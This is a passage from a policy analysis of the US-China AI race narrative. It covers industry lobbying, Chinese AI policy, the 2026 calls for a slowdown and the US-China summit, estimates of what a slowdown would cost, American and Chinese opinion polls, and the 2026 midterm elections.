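This looks a lot like a haphazard rush to adopt AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's sentence no longer describes the US government. But the officials involved wanted to cut spending and write rules faster. Cutting spending is also the aim of a Medicare trial that began in six states in January 2026, in which companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments are necessary and earn a share of the money saved. A human clinician must make any decision to refuse coverage. Competition with China isn't needed to explain why a government would want to spend less on contracts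 and knee operations.

Narayanan has described the government's task as a balance between hasty adoption and runaway bureaucracy. Accidents in office work do little to correct that balance, because a veteran whose clinic loses a contractor, or a pensioner who waits longer for an operation, may never learn that software played a part. American journalists, courts and inspectors at least have a chance of finding out. Wang argues that China has crushed the independent groups that might turn private complaints into public pressure, so a mistake in a Chinese ministry will lead to stricter rules mainly if the state notices it and decides to act.

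## What officials and companies say about a race

American officials cited China when they loosened the rules on driverless cars, but technology companies had used the same argument against regulation for years. Researchers have gone through hearings, speeches and lobbying papers to find out who talks about a race and what they want from it. Their work is convincing on both points but much less convincing on whether the talk changed any rules.

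### Who talks about a race

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, published an early account of the race argument in 2023, covering competition law, data privacy and public funding for AI. Companies argued that new rules on competition and privacy would help China. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in 2018 that requiring consent for facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. A photographer captured his private notes for a Senate hearing that year, which included a reply to any proposal to split up his company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 twelve former security officials signed a letter warning that antitrust bills would endanger national security. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

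Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, covered more recent lobbying in an April 2026 study with Lu, Snell and Hashim. Lu set out much of their evidence in Transformer. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the race argument from 2017 to 2026 through advertisements, company papers and testimony to Congress. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

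Lu acknowledges that some of the people who push the idea of a race surely believe it. She also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the think tanks that shaped President Biden's policy on China. Her examples show that many companies used the argument, but she chose them because they mention China, so we can't tell from them how often companies lobbied without mentioning China.

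Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He draws his evidence from speeches, hearings and the proposals that companies sent the White House in March 2025 for its AI Action Plan. In those proposals, OpenAI warned that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. By Lu's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every one of its proposals.

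The companies had good reason to write this way whatever they believed, because a company that wants something from a government will naturally describe it as serving the government's stated aims. Trump had already made global AI dominance an official goal, and Google's submission quoted that goal with approval. Although the submissions are good evidence of what the companies wanted, they do little to show that the companies had persuaded anyone.

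Some opponents of regulation warn that China will win because it has no rules, while others cite China's rules as a reason not to have any. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as one theme of the testimony, meaning the belief that American companies' work promotes the country's values and interests. It quotes one speaker who cautioned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place".

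### Did the talk change the rules?

A fellow at the think tank New America told Lu that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. What happened to the rules that companies opposed by invoking China is a rough test of that claim.

| Year | Who invoked China | What they opposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CCIA, the tech industry group | Four antitrust bills in Congress | None became law |
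| 2022 | US Chamber of Commerce | A federal data privacy bill | It did not pass |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | California's SB 1047 | The governor vetoed it, then signed a narrower law a year later |
| 2025 | American Edge Project, which Meta funds | Separate AI laws in each state | States passed well over 100 |

The opponents won three times out of four, but Congress passes very few laws on technology, so most of these bills would probably have failed anyway. The privacy bill stalled partly because Californian Democrats feared it would weaken their own state's law. Newsom said he objected to SB 1047 because it singled out large, expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The federal moratorium on state AI laws also failed, even though its supporters mentioned China.

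The government did not always accept the argument either. The AI Now Institute points out that Biden rejected it outright in his 2021 order on competition, which said the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition at home. Meanwhile, China was enforcing competition law more strictly against Alibaba and Tencent, although American companies had warned that their Chinese rivals faced no such pressure.

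Biden and Trump also drew different conclusions from the same belief in a race. Under Biden, officials who feared that China might be first to reach AGI restricted its access to advanced chips, but they also added a safety rule that made American companies report on their largest training runs. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, defended Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order by pointing to DeepSeek's R1 model. He complained that Biden had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same to its own.

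Sacks's statement is almost exactly what we would expect an official to say in a race to the bottom, but he was using a Chinese success to justify a decision that the administration had already made. Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal.

Rivalry had a much clearer effect on chip controls and public spending. The United States would not have designed the chip controls of October 2022 without a rival in mind, and the AI Now Institute thinks the race may have been the most effective argument for public spending on AI. Even on chips, though, companies disagreed about what winning required, and each could make a patriotic argument for the policy it preferred. Anthropic wanted tighter controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

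### How Chinese leaders describe AI

Chinese leaders talk about AI as a contest between great powers. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that China must occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. In April 2025, according to Abiri, he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country", clearly meaning the United States, of seeking technological hegemony and building exclusive clubs.

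Chinese officials rarely describe it as a race to superintelligence. Transformer reports that China's AI Plus plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the latest five-year plan, from March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through the whole economy over decades. The Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", so it may suggest a versatile tool more than a machine that outthinks people.

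Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". By their account, most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is near, and its leaders want AI mainly to move the economy away from low-cost exports. They think the race to AGI is really between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it.

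The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have all said they want AGI, but their companies have much less to spend than the largest American ones. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to testimony to Congress published by Brookings. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

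### Could Beijing be hiding a race?

Public statements are weak evidence of what a secretive government intends. A state that wanted to reach superintelligence first would have good reason to talk about AI in factories and clinics instead. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

Low spending also doesn't settle whether China wants to race, because American controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy. The lack of any move to centralise computing power is better evidence that it doesn't. According to Transformer, a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require such a move. China could make it with the chips it already has, and it would be hard to hide because private companies would lose chips they were using.

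Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has shown the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race. That point was stronger a year ago, before Washington used export controls to force the withdrawal of two models and Beijing proposed licences for exporting China's best models.

A more serious worry is that China may start racing because it thinks the United States already is, as in a trust dilemma. There is a little evidence of how this could happen. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, while Chinese and foreign experts were meeting at an AI conference in Shanghai. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at the conference said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

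That is one person's complaint, and China added AI rules the following year. But the danger doesn't depend on how its leaders currently see AI. They could easily keep their present rules for chatbots while starting a crash programme to build superintelligence, and outsiders might learn of it late. Their speeches and plans are decent evidence that no such programme was a national priority up to early 2026, but we can learn very little from them about what Beijing would do if it came to believe that an American company was about to build superintelligence.

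### A call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's abilities. He warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. He also wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and report incidents, and promised that Anthropic would do so whether or not its rivals did.

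Amodei was an unlikely person to propose this. He told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, as Abiri recalls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published four months before his essay, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. The essay didn't necessarily contradict this, because Amodei could want a lead over China so that America could slow down without falling behind. But his critics could now quote his company's warnings about China against him.

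Several of his biggest competitors agreed with him, including Altman and Elon Musk, who did so the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, indicated his agreement too. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until at least 2027, and that the company had discussed pausing some tests, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

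On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, arguing that it would let China overtake the United States. He also told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

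Johnson's refusal is the best evidence so far of a leader citing China to reject limits on building AI. He rejected both a moratorium and an emergency session, and gave China as the reason each time. But no bill was ready for a vote, so he risked nothing by saying this. He also said he wanted companies to lead in making AI safer, a position many Republicans would take even if China had no AI industry.

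Opponents also gave reasons other than China. Trump called the danger a "hoax" during a call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, in front of a conference audience. Huang also thinks the risks are overblown, and his company profits when others build AI quickly. David Sacks said that Amodei's proposal looked like an attempt to lock out newer competitors. He told the companies that if their own models frightened them, they should slow down without asking anyone's permission. He also suspected that they wanted to avoid lawsuits over cyberattacks.

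Sacks had a point that the companies didn't need permission to slow down, since no law stopped them. Amodei answered that one company acting alone would not be enough. The companies that backed him were all American, so an agreement among them would have removed much of the competitive pressure before anyone had to negotiate with Beijing. The dispute fits Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's view that the hardest race to stop is between American companies.

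### What the summit produced

Less than two weeks after the essay, Xi came to Washington for a three-day summit. Beijing had reason to see Amodei's proposal as containment. It would have let democracies agree on the rules first and bring China in afterwards, an arrangement much like the exclusive clubs that China's ambassador had complained about. Anthropic was also still pressing for America to keep its lead.

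The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to work on better crisis communication between their armed forces. Neither side promised to slow down, limit its models or let the other inspect anything.

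The channel could still matter in an emergency. If an AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, for instance, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was not an act of war. But the channel would do little to stop either government from approving unsafe models.

Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi was more cautious in public and called on both countries to keep AI under human control. But he did not publicly offer to slow down either, so the summit did not show whether China would have matched an American offer.

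After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States led China by at least a year, and perhaps two, and would not be "putting on brakes". In the race models, a leader usually neglects safety because it fears a close rival. Trump claimed a comfortable lead and still refused to give up any of it for safety. His position is more consistent with believing that the danger is exaggerated than with fearing it but feeling forced to race.

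### What a slowdown would cost

How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how much China's progress relies on American progress. In late 2026 ChinaTalk published an estimate that combines earlier work by two research groups. Epoch AI had found that Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months on average. That figure uses public release dates, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, so ChinaTalk thinks the true gap is about two months longer.

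The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the leading American companies would be about 13 months ahead of the Chinese ones if China could not learn from American models. The estimate is based on past trends and on the American companies having about 16 times as much computing power. Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

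ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A company a few months behind can copy another model's answers, buy training data more cheaply, use methods that others have already tested, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that if Chinese companies could do none of this, they would be 13 to 14 months behind the public American models instead of six or seven.

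Slowing down might set American companies back less than people assume. If they held back each new model for an extra six months of safety testing, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. According to ChinaTalk, such delays would probably preserve the true gap between the two and might even widen it.

Limits on the computing power that companies use to develop AI would reduce America's lead more, but ChinaTalk still doubts that they would end it. Each step forward in AI takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company can give up a lot of it without falling back very far. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power puts a company 13 months ahead, and each doubling counts equally, then giving up half its computing power would set a company back a little over three months.

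The estimate has several weaknesses:

- The evidence on distillation is thin. It relies partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, and other researchers' estimates vary a good deal.
- Chinese companies might be better at getting more from each chip. ChinaTalk doubts this, because American companies can run more experiments and probably have the strongest researchers.
- American companies are getting better at preventing distillation. Anthropic says that early evidence points to a fall of 90 to 99 percent in the data that others extract from its models, though it expects attackers to find ways around its defences.

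The last of these could reverse the argument. If American companies stopped China from learning from their models, their lead would grow, but Chinese progress would no longer depend on American progress. Each month that a slowdown delayed American companies would then shorten their lead by a month. American companies have probably not stopped this learning yet, because when a model edits files or runs tests on a customer's computer, its actions remain visible even if the company hides its reasoning. Chinese companies seem to have learned the most in coding, where models do this kind of work.

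A complete halt would also be much riskier than a slowdown. Chinese companies could keep learning from the models already on the market, and a seven-month lead would not last long.

Delaying a model's release protects the public more than it protects the company's own staff and systems. It gives testers more time and keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but the company can keep building more powerful models in the meantime. A delay would not address Amodei's main concern about how fast the models' abilities were growing.

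Despite these problems, the estimate undercuts Johnson's claim that regulation would lose the race. The gain from lax rules, g in the worked example, looks fairly small for a rule that delays releases by a few months. A rule on how hospitals use AI would reduce the lead even less, since it would hardly slow the companies that build frontier models.

### Building models or using them

Most American talk of a race is about developing AI. Companies have cited China when asking for data centres, chip controls, access to copyrighted text and exemption from state laws on frontier models. The September dispute was also about development, since Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly and Johnson refused to require this.

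The Trump administration has given adoption more weight than Biden's did. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Transformer reports that David Sacks defined winning as getting the world to run on American technology instead of China's. In practice this means selling American chips and models to other countries, which does not require looser safety checks at home.

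Companies have also cited the race to promote adoption at home. OpenAI gave beating China as a reason for the government to use more AI, and Abiri quotes Anthropic asking for the removal of "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". These were general requests, and faster government purchasing doesn't require skipping safety tests. Except with driverless cars, officials have seldom cited China when relaxing a particular check on how people use AI.

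Chinese officials talk about adoption more than American officials do, but they mostly justify it by pointing to economic growth and an ageing population. When Xi talks about competition, he tends to mean chips and core technology. So in both countries, talk of rivalry is mainly about who can build AI, and Americans who wanted to slow down frontier models would have to overcome much more of it than those who wanted to regulate medical software.

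## What the public thinks: surveys and experiments in both countries

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Mike Johnson both warned Americans that slowing AI down would please or help China. If voters don't accept that, or don't care much which country leads, politicians gain little by giving up safety rules to stay ahead. Their government then has less reason to race than its speeches suggest.

This argument comes mostly from pollsters and campaigners. In 2024 TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that voters disagreed with the tech industry's story about China. The poll came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more cautious AI development. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, saw a "disconnect" between voters and people in power. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include actors and musicians worried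 about their jobs, commissioned the survey. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) make the argument more carefully in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, writing that as AI becomes an issue in mass politics, public preferences increasingly shape which rules elected officials "can credibly pursue".

Narayanan and Kapoor do not make this argument. They come closest to it in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay when they mention the backlash against nuclear power.

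### Most Americans want to lead

Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 85 percent of American adults in a Gallup survey thought countries were already competing for the most advanced AI. Seventy-nine percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate how important it was for their country to be the world leader in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent gave a score of 6 or more and 37 percent gave a 10. Support looks much weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Forty-three percent called American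 leadership in developing AI extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not at all important.

The two results are closer than they look. Including Pew's "somewhat" answers, 77 percent of Americans thought leadership mattered, compared with RAND's 72 percent. About 45 percent of RAND's respondents chose 9 or 10, close to Pew's 43 percent. So around three quarters of Americans want their country to lead, and a little under half feel strongly about it.

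RAND went too far in concluding that the public agrees with the White House that winning the race should be a top national priority, because respondents weren't asked to give anything up or to compare leadership with other goals. In September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults how important several AI goals were for the government. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

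Many Americans also think their country is behind China. Pew Research Center found that 36 percent believed China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12 percent believed the United States was, while the rest called it even or were unsure. In several of the race models, a competitor who is slightly behind has the strongest reason to cut corners, so voters who think the United States is behind ought to be easy to persuade that rules help China.

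### When people have to choose

A question about leadership alone lets people ask for everything. Pollsters have also made them choose.

The polling firm Change Research posed the choice between stricter AI rules and leading China most plainly, in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* that a majority preferred stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China", but does not give the size of the majority. Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than opposed it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and Gallup's survey report similar majorities.

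A Politico poll from September 2026 is the main exception. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk.

| Pollster and date | The careful option | The fast option | Result | Source |
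|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Move as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose care | TIME |
| Gallup, 2025 | Maintain rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9%, with 11% unsure | Vigers and Lall |
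| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, to manage risks to the country | Advance rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% | Fox News |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Less strict rules | A majority for stricter rules | Swartz |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slow down to reduce the risk, and perhaps fall behind | Do not accept falling behind | Split | Goddard |

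The wording of some of these polls favors caution. The AI Policy Institute described its careful option as keeping dangerous tools away from foreign adversaries, so a voter who mainly wanted to beat China could choose it. Fox News named China in the fast option but didn't say that the careful one would make America lose its lead. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which sounds less drastic than adding new ones, and did not ask which rules people had in mind. However, Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank devoted to American technological competitiveness, which had no obvious interest in finding that 80 percent of Americans would accept slower progress.

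Support for caution seems to shrink as its drawbacks grow. Four in five people accept slower progress, a smaller majority accepts that China may take the lead, and people are divided when asked about slowing down and falling behind. But these polls also differ in other ways. Politico's poll ran on 13–15 September, starting the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Trump attacked the idea on the 14th. Some Republicans may have been reacting to Trump. A pollster could settle whether the drawbacks reduce support by randomly assigning people in the same sample to versions of the question with different drawbacks.

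The Politico poll allows one comparison within a single group, Trump's 2024 voters. According to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax, 44 percent of them supported a pause in developing more powerful AI, and 40 percent wanted development to continue. Yet nearly half also said the United States must not fall behind other countries, even if keeping the lead means taking risks. Mentioning a rival apparently makes many of these voters less cautious.

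Respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted AI development to slow down, but most also said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views conflict only if slowing down would make the United States lose its lead. If ChinaTalk is right that delaying new models would barely narrow the gap, the United States could slow down and keep most of its lead.

All of these questions concern AI in general, and mostly its development. None was about whether hospitals should skip clinical testing to keep up with Chinese hospitals, which would be the best test of public support for a civilian race. People who would accept a smaller lead in exchange for safer AI would probably also oppose making their own hospital less safe to protect that lead.

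### Choosing between invented rules

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg, political scientists at Swedish universities, ran an experiment that avoids some problems of polling. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented packages. A phone maker might use one to learn whether customers care more about the camera or the battery. It would show them pairs of imaginary phones, with each feature varied at random. If people pick the phones with the better camera much more often, whatever else those phones have, the camera matters to them.

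Here the packages were proposals for regulating AI, and each had three features:

- **Purpose:** to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or to strengthen "technological innovation in AI"
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms
- **Level:** national or international

Each person compared nine pairs, three about AI at work, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set of three, the researchers described the benefits and risks of AI in that area.

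People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. This gap understates the preference for safety when the two aims competed directly, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43 percent of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, people chose the one aimed at safety about 60 percent of the time. The preference was just as strong for workplaces and policing as for warfare, so fear of weapons does not explain it.

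Americans, Britons and Germans had among the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but only weakly, with a p-value of 0.072. If people in China had no preference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 7 of every 100 such surveys, and researchers normally want fewer than 5. The main analysis gives extra weight to groups that rarely join online panels, and without those weights the Chinese result meets that threshold. Chinese respondents therefore probably lean slightly towards safety rather than being indifferent.

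Chinese respondents still agreed that AI requires regulation, with an average score of 5.59 out of 7, the highest of the seven countries and a little above the American 5.40. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on innovation because they want the economic growth it brings. Wanting that growth would be a reason for looser rules even without an American rival.

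Rivalry may have affected answers about whether rules should be national or international. People in the other five countries preferred international rules, but the Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

About 39 percent of respondents failed a fairly demanding attention check, but excluding them hardly changes the results. A bigger limitation is that the proposals never mentioned a rival or a lead. The experiment measured which aim people prefer when they are not told that safety would reduce national power, so its results are not grounds for dismissing the Politico poll.

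### Do warnings about a race change minds?

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether messages about a race with China could change American opinion. Their experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, was about military AI, so it is useful here mainly as history.

All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China, in fields such as autonomous weapons and surveillance. Some then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a security official who wanted America to invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

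The researchers then asked whether America should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work with China to avoid the dangers even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and agreement with one barely predicted agreement with the other. The finding that voters want both to slow down and to stay ahead is evidently not new.

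Only the article quoting Musk made a clear difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The patriotic article may have added little because everyone in the experiment had already read that a race was starting, so its lack of a clear effect doesn't show that talk of a race fails to sway the public. The Musk result is also uncertain, since much the same warning beside a quotation from Hawking had no clear effect. The experiment also dates from 2018, when hardly anyone had used a chatbot.

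### What people in China say

In April 2024 researchers surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. According to China Brief's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024), 80 percent thought AI would do more good than harm, and 85 percent wanted the government to regulate it. Only 17 percent were worried that AI might eventually threaten the human race. Forty-three percent opposed a six-month worldwide pause in building large AI systems, while 35 percent supported it. American polls a year earlier had found majority support for a similar pause.

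Sixty-one percent of the students also disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States, while 26 percent agreed. This suggests that most of them don't want their government to win at any cost, though the question didn't cover what China should do if the United States refused to cooperate.

China Brief also cites a survey of the Chinese public by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research organisation in Beijing. Ninety-one percent of respondents wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance covering every large model used in social services. Only 27 percent supported a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The first result is more relevant to civilian AI because it concerns how institutions use models rather than how fast companies build them.

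The students may not have answered candidly. The survey was anonymous, but they had to give their WeChat IDs to get paid, and people in China use WeChat for much of daily life. Their support for regulation and for cooperation with America also matches the government's own position. China Brief counters that Americans support regulation in similar numbers, which makes the Chinese figure at least plausible. Even if the answers were candid, students at two elite universities are a poor guide to the views of farmers or factory workers.

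Censorship creates another problem, which better anonymity would not fix. A KPMG survey found that 69 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Wang warns against taking such acceptance at face value. Censors have removed articles warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work, for example. The authorities also deleted posts by the law professor Lao Dongyan and suspended her account after she criticised state surveillance. Some people may therefore hide their doubts from pollsters, and others may answer honestly but never have encountered the arguments against AI.

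The conjoint experiment partly avoids this problem. A choice between two mixed packages reveals little about any one person's opinions, and Chinese respondents can favor safety or innovation without seeming disloyal, because their government promotes both. But they also preferred government to companies and national rules to international ones. Those preferences suit the Party, and we can't tell whether respondents sincerely held them or were being cautious.

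Chinese opinion can still reach the government when it suits officials to listen. Wang notes that people may complain openly about scams and lost jobs, and that a Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not fire a man because AI had taken over his job. Beijing also restrained carmakers within weeks of the Xiaomi crash, although it faced no election. Change Research asked Americans whether they would accept strict rules if that let China take the lead, but none of these surveys asked people in China the equivalent question about the United States.

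### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was a real issue for the first time. Voters objected most visibly to data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent a major factor, and 76 percent would oppose one in their own community (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 2026). Two thirds of voters in the same poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

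Voters also approved 40 of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The exact tally is a little uncertain because trackers counted the measures differently.

In an August survey of 1,000 adults by the same researchers, 65 percent opposed having a data centre in their community. When asked to explain why in their own words, 28 percent of opponents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent the cost of electricity or water. Another 13 percent distrusted AI or the industry in general. Opponents were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographic differences.

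This is close to the politics we would expect from the local-harm argument. Neighbours know where a data centre is and who owns it, and they can vote against the people who approved it. Trump treats data centres as essential to the country's success in AI, but most of the people who would have to live beside one were not persuaded. Even politicians who had courted the industry gave way. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", then said in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. He still lost the election to a Democrat who called his change of position a sham.

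A voter can oppose a nearby data centre, though, and still want America to build many elsewhere. The votes are therefore weak evidence that Americans would give up the lead. Noise and higher electricity bills are also much easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis.

The Democratic victory also should not be read as a vote for stricter AI rules. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were not the most important issue, and Nazzaro and Frazin rank the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy above them. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that Wisconsin voters ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

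Voters also did not think Democrats were better at dealing with AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small lead on that question in mid-September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a negligible difference in AP-NORC's poll later that month. In that poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

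Campaign results don't clearly show whether voters want stricter AI regulation either. Public First, which favours stricter regulation and has backing from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won. Its rival, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and has backing from technology investors, spent at least $54 million. Of its 48 candidates, 41 won, but NDTV Profit notes that many of them were in safe seats. Leading the Future also helped defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had led the push for AI laws in California and Colorado.

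How the winners interpret the result may matter more. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that some members of Congress see it as a mandate to act against the technology industry. More than two dozen House members from both parties have since formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that its members want to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership, which is roughly what voters tell pollsters they want. A politician who believes that voters want stricter rules may support them even if most voters were thinking about petrol prices when they voted.

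### Why the majority does not simply get its way

Polls had found large majorities for caution since at least 2024, but Congress had still not passed a major AI safety law by the end of 2026. One reason is that voters agree on caution but not on who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. These results are no guide to whether federal law should override state law. Opinion was clearer on testing, with 72 percent of Gallup's respondents wanting independent experts to check AI systems before release.

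Policymakers may also care less about safety than the public does. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, a good education and a managerial or professional job preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than other respondents did. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it deserves some caution, but other surveys suggest the same. Pew found that 50 percent of Americans with a university degree thought it very important for their country to lead in AI, compared with 39 percent of those without one. In RAND's survey, people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for age, sex and education. They were no more worried than others about China taking the lead, which suggests they were thinking more about the technology's benefits than about the rival.

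The elites in the experiment were well-off graduates, not White House advisers, and they were also keener than other people for governments rather than companies to write the rules. The difference between them and other people is too small to explain American policy by itself. But someone who spends time mainly with such people could easily underestimate how many voters would give up some of the American lead for safety.

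A president may also listen mainly to his own supporters. Trump presents his AI policy as a patriotic contest, but only 31 percent of adults approved of how he was handling AI in September 2026. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that leading in AI was extremely or very important (54 percent against 34 percent). Trump's voters were close to evenly divided on a pause, so he could refuse to slow down without defying most of them.

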